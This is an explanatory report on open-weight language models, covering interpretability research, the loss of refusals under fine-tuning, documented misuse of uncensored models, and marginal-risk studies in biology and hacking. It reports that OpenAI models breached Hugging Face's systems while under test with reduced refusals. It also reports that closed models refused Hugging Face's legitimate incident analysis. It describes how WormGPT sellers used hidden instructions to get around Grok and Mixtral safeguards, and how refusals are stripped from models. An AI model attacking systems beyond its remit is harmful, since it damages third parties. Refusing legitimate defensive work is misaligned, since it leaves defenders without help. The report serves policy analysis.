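Some research needs only a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, working mainly with the full-size GPT-2.

The researchers ran the model three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run, it completed a sentence normally, for instance by placing the Space Needle in Seattle. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal value from the first run to see how much of the right answer's probability came back.

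On average, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one value in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the parts of the model that process each token separately, and much less from the parts that move information between tokens.

The team then changed the weights in one of those places so that the model put the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, such edits produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* led to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which traced facts in GPT-J and found a similar structure.

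A successful edit shows that changing one place in a model is enough to change its answer, but not that the fact is stored only there. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. Their work required access to read and alter a model's internals, and it would have worked much the same way on a model that refuses dangerous requests. People who edit refusals out of chat models rely on the same access.

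### Following a model as it learns

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a point of grammar. With checkpoints, they can see when a feature forms. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks this for linguistic features, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks it for the last part of a model, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction.

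In one analysis in *Learning to Read Out*, 24.1% of the features in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia appeared early in training and then faded. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, the share dropped to 0.02%. The result depended heavily on which checkpoints they included, which matters to other researchers using the method. This would have been hard to discover without the closely spaced checkpoints that EleutherAI saved at the start of training.

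Pythia has also been useful outside computer science. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that as a language model learns the formal rules of language, its internal activity becomes better at predicting activity in the left side of the human brain than in the right. The researchers mainly used OLMo-2, a newer model with many checkpoints, but also tested two sizes of Pythia to check that the result was not specific to one model.

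*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 of Pythia's checkpoints at each of five sizes. To see how far separately trained models organise information in the same way, it compares pairs that differ only in their training seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

It is less clear whether this research has made AI safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey whose senior advisers include Stella Biderman of the Pythia team, describes it as unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and lists malicious use of interpretability among the field's risks. EleutherAI was right that published weights would lead to more interpretability research, but the benefit to safety is still partly unproven.

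### OLMo and newer open suites

Pythia's age limits what researchers can learn from it about current models. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Pythia's largest version scores about as well as guessing on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 has built several generations of more modern open models under the name OLMo.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It also published the training data, the code and all the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call this collection the "model flow" in *Olmo 3*. The largest version trained for step-by-step reasoning performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a leading open-weight model of its size, after training on about a sixth as much text.

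Access to a model's training data matters for studies of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. If the test questions were in the model's earlier training data, random rewards can work as well as proper ones, because the training only brings out answers the model had already learned. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed overlapping material from their practice questions. Outsiders can't check for such overlap in an open-weight model whose developer keeps the data private.

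Building a model like Olmo 3 is still expensive. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 data-centre GPUs. At a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, that comes to:

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The figure leaves out most of the experiments that led to the final design, and few university groups could pay even this much.

Other groups have published similar collections. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major training stage, including those that turn a base model into an assistant. *SwaFlow* (2026) provides the order of the training data and 386 saved training states. Other researchers can resume training from any of these states.

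On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, an update of the Pythia approach. It has five base models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints in total. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single server with eight high-end GPUs, so a modestly funded group could repeat its pretraining. Ai2 also found that it could use the four smaller models to predict the largest model's average test score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that researchers can learn something about larger models from inexpensive experiments on small ones.

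### Studies that need a model without refusals

Most of the research on Pythia and GPT-J did not depend on the models' lack of refusal training, because the researchers were not studying harmful requests. A chat model that refuses to write malware can still answer factual questions, such as where the Space Needle is. Refusal training would, however, have complicated some comparisons by adding another stage that changes the weights.

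Researchers who study refusals do need a model without refusal training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked why some models lose their refusals more easily than others. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages or mathematics. One copy was trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism or safer versions.

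All six then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this they behaved almost identically. Finally, the team trained them on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers, a common way to make assistants more helpful, and measured how many refusals they lost:

loss = refusal rate before − refusal rate after

The copy trained on web text lost 32.2 percentage points, and the copy trained on safety text lost 24.0. Training on safety text helped only if it came just before instruction tuning. The team found the same effect in Pythia-1B.

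Both copies lost many of their refusals, so the safety text offered only partial protection. It had almost no effect on an OLMo-2 checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, because 500 million more tokens added only about 0.01%. If the effect depends on the proportion of safety text, such a model would need around 40 billion tokens of it. The team had only 219 million unique tokens, so a company training a large model could not simply copy the method.

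Lu and colleagues could run the experiment because they had a model that had never learned to refuse, and could add the same refusal training to every copy. A chat model with its refusals removed would have worked poorly, because its earlier safety training might still have affected it in other ways. Comparing a model before and after refusal training, as Meta did in its toxicity figures for Llama 2, also requires the original base model. Such research is a good reason to publish base models, but a much weaker one for publishing the uncensored chat models that hobbyists make.

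### Would supervised access have been enough?

A developer can let outside researchers study a model without giving them the weights. It would have to offer different things for different studies:

| Research | What it used | What a closed developer would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping pronouns | Weights, data and its order, checkpoints | Repeating part of the training on altered text |
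| Memorisation | Weights, data and its order | Running the test on the private training text |
| Number of mentions | Weights, data, checkpoints | Word counts for the data and access to old checkpoints |
| Finding and editing facts | Weights | Reading and changing the model's internal values |
| Following features | Weights, checkpoints | Internal values from many checkpoints |
| Loss of refusals | Checkpoints, no refusal training | Further training from an early checkpoint |

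All of this is technically possible. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a developer can offer a base model through an API. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes deeper access that lets outsiders see a model's internal activity and fine-tune the model. Such access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, but developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or inviting researchers to work on site.

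Developers have rarely offered this much. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that existing APIs were too limited for much outside research. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators could still only send a model questions and read its answers.

Developers of closed models can run careful experiments themselves. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. This is a cleaner comparison than outsiders could make with two finished products, but outsiders can't repeat it with OpenAI's models.

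Even generous access leaves the developer in control of who does research and on what. When Meta chose who could use OPT-175B, it favoured applicants with earlier publications, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. Companies often withdraw old models, but a researcher in 2026 can still download the same Pythia files that others used in 2023 and check their results.

Supervised access is better suited to questions about the most capable models, since studying Pythia can't show how a much stronger system behaves. The research benefits came mostly from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. They make a strong case for publishing small, well-documented base models, but they don't show that researchers need the weights of the strongest ones. EleutherAI's argument that some effects appear only at larger sizes still has some merit, because a study of only Pythia's smallest models would have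 missed the link with word counts.

### When closed models would not help

An incident in July 2026 provided a different argument for open weights. Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests.

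The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed within the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report* that Hugging Face later identified the closed models, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a passage from Hugging Face's fuller account that credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the agent's encrypted code.

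OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its own closed models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability, and that it had reduced their refusals for the test.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

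Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion. It called the incident "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports Sacks's view. Hugging Face did not report removing any refusals from GLM-5.2, so the case shows the value of a model that will do security work, not of one that never refuses. It is also only one company's experience, and other closed models might have been more helpful.

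The model's strength mattered much more here than in most research on Pythia. GLM-5.2 was about a month old and reportedly about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An old base model would have been little use for analysing a sophisticated attack. A developer can only give defenders this kind of help by publishing a strong model, which attackers can also download.

Supervised access might have solved part of the problem. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Earlier admission might have let Hugging Face use those models for its investigation. But Hugging Face would have been sending its logs and credentials to OpenAI before either company had publicly identified OpenAI's models as the attackers.

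## Recorded misuse

People have used uncensored open-weight models for cybercrime, propaganda and sexual content, but the evidence varies widely by case. In the table below, "confirmed" means a government or investigator has reported direct evidence. "Inferred" means investigators identified the misuse from traces, such as error messages left in a published text. "Claimed" means the only source is the person who used or sold the model.

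| Case | Kind of misuse | Open-weight model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | Chatbot sold to criminals | GPT-J | Claimed by its maker |
| 686 accounts on X, 2024 | Election propaganda | Dolphin | Inferred from the posts |
| CopyCop, 2024–2025 | Russian fake news sites | Versions of Llama 3 | AI server confirmed; model inferred |
| HitlerGPT | Imitation of Hitler | Pythia | Software confirmed; no known use |
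| Pro-ISIS chat room | Research on explosives | Not named | Claimed by the user |
| Muah.AI | Sexual role-play | Dolphin | Inferred from users' discussions |

### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT is the best-known criminal product linked to an open-weight model. A Portuguese programmer began selling it on a hacking forum in mid-2023 for 500 to 5,000 euros, advertising it as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He told Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, that WormGPT had used the open-weight model GPT-J from the start and had about 200 paying customers.

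Both statements come from the seller. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says only that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on GPT-J. Its maker said he wasn't doing it for the money, but if all 200 customers paid the advertised prices, the service took in between 100,000 and 1 million euros.

How well WormGPT worked is also uncertain. The security company SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers of Krebs on Security looked at the same email and thought it was an obvious fake. Nobody tested the email on people who didn't know what it was.

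WormGPT's maker said it was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusals). After press coverage, he blocked several subjects, including murder, kidnapping, ransomware and financial crime, while telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware that antivirus programs could not detect. The service closed in August 2023 because of media exposure, according to Apostol's *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* (2025).

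Other sellers have reused the WormGPT name. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* reported that researchers at the network security company Cato found two new versions on sale in 2025. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The other sent its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's closed model, through the ordinary API. Both used hidden instructions to get around the models' safeguards, so neither seller needed a model with its refusals removed, and the Grok version didn't need open weights.

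Many products like WormGPT may not work as advertised. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, the security company Sophos read four criminal forums and found several WormGPT imitators, along with accusations that some were scams. Many forum users thought AI tools were overrated and unsuitable for writing malware. Some worried that antivirus programs would catch AI-written code, or that using it would expose them.

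Criminals can also make their own uncensored model instead of buying access to one. WYSU reported that a cybercrime forum user who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another user recommended the free program that automates removing refusals. This shows that criminals know about the program, but not that either person used it in a scam.

### How Lin and colleagues searched for uncensored models

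*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and three colleagues, is the most detailed study of criminal services built on uncensored models. To find these models, the researchers could not test all of the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, because installing each one would have taken at least ten minutes. Publishers' descriptions are often incomplete, but many name a model's training data and the older model it was based on.

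The team collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. It then built a network linking models and datasets to the ones they were made from by fine-tuning, merging or compression. If a model's page doesn't mention refusals but lists an uncensored parent and a set of harmful training examples, the model probably doesn't refuse much either.

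A neural network made this judgement for every point. Each point v starts with a list of numbers, h, that summarises its description. The program then calculates a new list from those of its neighbours, u:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u)

Here W is a table of numbers that the program learns, and α(v,u) is the weight it gives to each neighbour. The weights for a point add up to 1, so a very informative neighbour can count for more than several uninformative ones. The program uses the new list to classify the model as censored or uncensored.

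The team labelled 2,436 models, half of them as uncensored, and used them to train and test the program. About 99% of the models that the program called uncensored had that label. A simple keyword search classified only 74% of models correctly. Most of the labels came from what publishers wrote about their models, so the test mainly measured how well the program predicted publishers' descriptions.

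The program classified 11,598 models as uncensored, about three quarters of them compressed copies. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them with 55 harmful requests each. These models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 models classified as censored. They answered 89% of the requests about malware but 40% of those for adult content. The team counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, so it could have mistaken an unusually worded refusal for compliance.

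The total includes unmodified base models such as GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The base version of Mistral 7B has the most downloads on the list, at almost 20 million. Developers use it in many kinds of ordinary products, so its downloads don't measure misuse.

### The services they found

To see who was using these models, the team searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text. It could identify the underlying models for 65 of the sites, often by examining network traffic, and 52 of those used at least one of the uncensored open-weight models. Some sites offered more than one kind of service:

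| Service | Websites |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play and similar | 37 |
| Uncensored chat | 15 |
| Hacking help and malicious code | 10 |
| Sexual stories and similar | 8 |

Lin and colleagues write of "hundreds of malicious applications", but their counts add up to 57, with 43 websites and 14 GitHub projects. They also classify sexual role-play and stories as malicious, although this material is often lawful when it involves only adults. Only the ten hacking services clearly relate to cybercrime, though security professionals can use some hacking tools for defence.

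The team found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, and it judged most of them harmless. It classified 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for role-play or stories. 10a Labs put the malicious share of such projects at 25%, but the two studies used different definitions, so the figures do not show an increase.

About 71% of the 52 websites also offered closed models or models that refuse some requests, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twenty-five sites used open-weight models commercially, although the models' licences did not allow it. The licences evidently did little to restrain these businesses, even though they operated in public.

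The team also searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, including WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run free models at home instead of paying for criminal chatbots. The free alternative may be one reason no later product has become as well known as WormGPT, since a chatbot that costs several hundred euros offers little that a free download doesn't.

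### Propaganda on X

Propaganda is better documented, mostly because its operators made mistakes. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 fake accounts on X that posted more than 130,000 replies to real users during the 2024 US election campaign. The accounts posed as conservative Americans, praised Donald Trump and attacked Democratic candidates. Many of the replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary users.

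In May 2024, one account posted a message introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, the name Dolphin appeared in many posts. Some also contained fragments of an instruction that Eric Hartford, Dolphin's creator, had published to make the model more compliant. These posts are strong but indirect evidence that the operator used Dolphin. It is much less certain who ran the accounts, though Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign was possible, perhaps likely.

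The operator had already used an OpenAI model to attack several Senate candidates, so producing this kind of propaganda did not require an uncensored model. The number of posts rose sharply around the time the operator switched to Dolphin, but the first presidential debate took place in the same month, which may explain the increase. Dolphin did not always comply, and one published reply was an apology for being unable to write the requested tweet.

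Few people responded to the posts. By mid-September the network had received 3,131 likes, or about one for every 40 posts. A typical post had several dozen views. If the average was 30, the total would be:

130,000 × 30 = 3.9 million views

That is a lot of exposure for a cheap operation, but views aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The network also backed candidates in two Republican primaries, and both lost. Darren Linvill thought AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024).

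Hartford told NBC News that he was "producing a tool that can be used for good and for evil" and called deceptive political messages an inevitable result of the technology, according to Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'*. He is probably right that someone would have done this anyway, since the operator began without his model.

### CopyCop

CopyCop is a Russian influence operation that runs fake news websites. In 2025 it set up more than 300 of them, aimed at countries such as the United States, France, Germany and Canada, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the security company Recorded Future. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

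The US Treasury says in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that a Moscow organisation used GRU money to build its own server for generative AI tools, to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. The GRU also helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury does not name the models.

Recorded Future thinks they are uncensored versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and names two candidates, one of them a Dolphin model. It has several pieces of evidence:

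- At a public discussion in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
- Dougan showed a French television crew a program that called software for running models locally.
- One article still contained a message from the model, which gave January 2023 as the end of its knowledge. The Llama model that Recorded Future suspects ends in March 2023, but models often get their own dates slightly wrong.

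This evidence makes it very likely that CopyCop runs its own uncensored models. The evidence for the two candidate models is weaker, because it depends partly on which uncensored versions of Llama are most popular.

Dougan complained that Western models were biased against the Russian point of view, and with downloaded weights he could train one on Russian state media. The results were often clumsy, and some published articles contained a request for clearer instructions instead of a news story. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals made the models worse at following instructions, though a model with only 8 billion parameters could easily make such mistakes anyway.

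Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant and says its stories regularly spread widely on social media. Most of that success seems to come from deepfake videos, invented documents and fake interviews, which sympathetic influencers share. The language models mainly rewrite ordinary news to make the sites look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, six had carried original CopyCop stories or attracted mentions on social media, and the other 29 just republished rewritten news. The models also make it cheap to publish in new languages, and in 2025 CopyCop added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

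### Violent extremism

There is less public evidence of misuse by violent extremists. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, told NPR that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. WYSU's report does not name the model or indicate that the answer was correct. People in such chat rooms have reason to exaggerate, so the message is better evidence of interest in these models than of a serious plot.

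Closed chatbots have a worse record of misuse than uncensored open-weight models. WYSU reports that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots that are designed to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants to hide a plot still has a reason to prefer a model on their own computer, because investigators may learn about such use only if they seize the computer and the user kept the conversations.

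HitlerGPT shows how little it takes to make an extremist chatbot. Its maker fine-tuned a small, 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 racist or Hitler-related prompts, and it responded to nearly all of them. Two models with refusal training, including one from OpenAI, refused more than 90%. An AI judge rated HitlerGPT's answers about 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, but the rating doesn't measure how persuasive they are. No investigator has reported anyone using HitlerGPT for recruitment or propaganda.

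In April 2026 a research centre showed members of the US House of Representatives what models without refusals would say. Congressman Andy Ogles warned afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", though WYSU pointed out that anyone can download it from Hugging Face and GitHub. The demonstration did not document any use of the models by terrorists.

### Sexual content and child abuse

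Sexual role-play was the most common service among the websites that Lin and colleagues examined. WYSU reported that several people on X have said they use models with refusals removed to make pornography. Those are the users' own claims, and what they describe may be legal.

Muah.AI, a role-play service, is a more serious case. It had more than 14,000 active users and called its two basic models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues worked out from users' discussions that both were versions of Dolphin. Subscriptions cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones included stronger models such as OpenAI's closed GPT-4.

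Lin and colleagues cite a press report that role-play prompts on Muah.AI included some about child sexual abuse. Muah.AI forbids such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have tried to disguise them. The site also offered closed models, so the evidence doesn't show which model answered any particular prompt. The case shows that a business built on uncensored models may still need rules, and can enforce them because the conversations pass through its service.

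AI-generated child sexual abuse material usually comes from image models rather than language models. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. This is probably the clearest case in which open weights have made a serious harm easier to cause, but it provides little evidence about language models. WYSU reports that people have also used popular closed chatbots to make such images.

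### Why the record misses cases and exaggerates others

Developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them, so published records tend to show more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if both are misused equally often.

Suppose criminals use closed models in 100 cases and local open-weight models in another 100. If investigators discover 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will report 20 cases with closed models and two with open-weight ones. Open-weight models would then account for about 9% of reported cases (2 of 22), although they were used in half of all cases.

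Careless operators are also easier to find than those who remove traces of AI use. Investigators recognised Dolphin in the X network because its operator published the model's output without reading it, and leftover messages helped Recorded Future study CopyCop. After press reports about CopyCop in 2024, its operators left fewer signs of AI use and seemed to be hiding it on purpose, according to Recorded Future (2024).

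Other pressures lead to exaggeration. Sellers of criminal chatbots want customers to believe that their products are powerful, and some may have no working product. Security companies earn money by protecting people from these threats. Unit 42, whose parent company sells defences, writes that malicious language models can cut the time needed to prepare an attack from hours or days to minutes. According to Stokel-Walker, the head of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails".

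Such warnings can still be right. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic has shown that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on known browser flaws. That finding suggests the model could help an attacker, but it doesn't document an actual attack.

By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports, listed 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. It grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as supported by strong evidence and 33 as suspected. The yearly count rose from five in 2023 to 177 in 2026, but the site warns that its figures reflect what people noticed and reported, which may have grown faster than the attacks themselves. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. In 170 of the 289, the reports don't name the model, so the list doesn't show how many attackers used open-weight models.

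## Measuring the added risk of published weights

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools. A record of misuse doesn't measure it, because the record doesn't show what people would have done without the model. The operator of the fake accounts on X had written similar posts with an OpenAI model before switching to Dolphin, so some of that propaganda would have appeared anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

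### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people are trying to break into the computers of small companies. With the tools they already have, 2% succeed. With a newly published model, 3% do. The release then adds:

1,000 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 10 successful attacks

If all the attackers used the model, investigators could link it to 30 break-ins, 20 of which would have happened without it. A supporter of the release could accurately describe the 10 extra break-ins as a rise of one percentage point, while an opponent could just as accurately call them a rise of 50%.

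The number of attackers may also change. If the model makes hacking easy enough to attract another 200 people, who also succeed 3% of the time, there are 36 break-ins and the release has added 16.

Severity matters as well. If each break-in costs the victim $50,000, ten more of them cost $500,000. If the model also helps attackers do more damage, so that the average cost rises to $80,000, the added harm is nearly three times as large:

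(30 × $80,000) − (20 × $50,000) = $1.4 million

A small chance of disaster can outweigh all of this. If each of the ten added break-ins had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading out of control and causing $10 billion in damage, the expected added harm from such disasters would be $100 million. Biological weapons get so much attention in this debate for the same reason, although very few people would try to make one.

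Defenders can use the model too. If it helps companies find and fix their weaknesses, and this prevents a share d of the 30 break-ins, 30 × (1 − d) remain. If d is one third, 20 remain, the same number as before the release, so the release does no net harm. If d is one half, 15 remain, five fewer than before. The effect on defence can therefore turn a net harm into a net benefit, but it is harder to measure than the effect on attackers because prevented break-ins are not reported.

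The result also depends on the baseline, meaning the situation without the release. Suppose a closed model with weak safeguards had already raised the success rate to 2.6%. Publishing the new model would then add four break-ins instead of ten. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because API safeguards can fail.

However, comparing each model with the one before it can hide a trend. Four releases in a row might each add two or three break-ins, which looks negligible each time, but together raise the total from 20 to 30. So it makes sense to also use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without a language model.

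### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a method from computer security. Before reaching a conclusion, an analyst works through six steps for one specific kind of misuse. One of their own examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software:

| Step | What the analyst establishes | Their answer for finding software flaws in 2024 |
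|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how | Hackers, small groups and states looking for flaws to attack |
| Existing risk | How much harm is possible without open models | Attackers need only one flaw, and have long had free tools to find them |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches for flaws, rewards for reporting them |
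| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use |
| Ease of defence | Whether protection can keep up | AI can help test software and detect attacks |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low in cybersecurity. It reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to create and good defences were hard to find. A single verdict on the risk of open models would therefore have been wrong about one of the two cases.

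Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

Its authors acknowledge that the framework has limits. It covers only dangers that have already been identified. It also doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or against what society loses if the developer keeps the model private, so it isn't enough on its own for deciding whether to publish.

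Another difficulty is that a comparison made on release day covers only the model as released, and people may later fine-tune it or connect it to better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a repeat evaluation. This is sensible, though the developer can't withdraw the weights if the second result is worse.

### Early studies of biological weapons

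The best-known early argument over marginal risk was about biology. In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon in which 17 people tried to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One version mostly refused, while the other, which had been modified to answer everything, gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus.

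Comparing the two versions was a fair way to test what refusals do, but no group used only the internet, so the exercise could not show what the model added to a search engine. In the worked example, this is like estimating the 3% without the 2%. Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism and pointed out that accurate information about dangerous pathogens was already public. Gopal and colleagues were more worried about future models than about Llama 2, but forecasting the added risk of those models also requires a baseline.

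In 2024 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a study in which teams of three planned a biological attack. The teams had up to seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. The comparison group had only the internet, and the other teams also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

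OpenAI ran a similar experiment that year with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale, the average accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

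Kapoor and colleagues cited both results as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and has to make everything work in practice.

These were better designs, but small studies can easily miss a real effect. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₀ and p₁, is roughly:

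n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.84 comes from combining the usual standard for statistical significance with the 80% target. For success rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives about 3,800 people per group. No biology study has come close to that size, so researchers score plans and answers instead of counting successes. The 2024 results are good evidence against a very large effect from the models of the time, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

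### What changed in biology

Later models helped people more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, but the gap was too large to dismiss. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out a serious risk.

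A novice with a good plan from a language model may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks similar to those used in making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of about one person. The novices with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

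The two trials suggest that by mid-2025 the best models could make up for a user's lack of knowledge much better than for a lack of practical skill. Both trials used closed models, but open-weight models have since caught up with those models in general ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. An overall score doesn't measure knowledge of biology, and a developer may have removed dangerous material from the training text. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that the 2024 finding of no significant effect applies to the models people can download.

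### GLM-5.3 and the tests of its hacking ability

Hacking is the main current test of marginal risk. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

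Besides finding a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner would not allow, such as taking control of the machine. ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached a reassuring conclusion about the risk from finding flaws, but they insisted that different cyber threats need separate analyses. Their conclusion therefore doesn't extend to a model that builds exploits.

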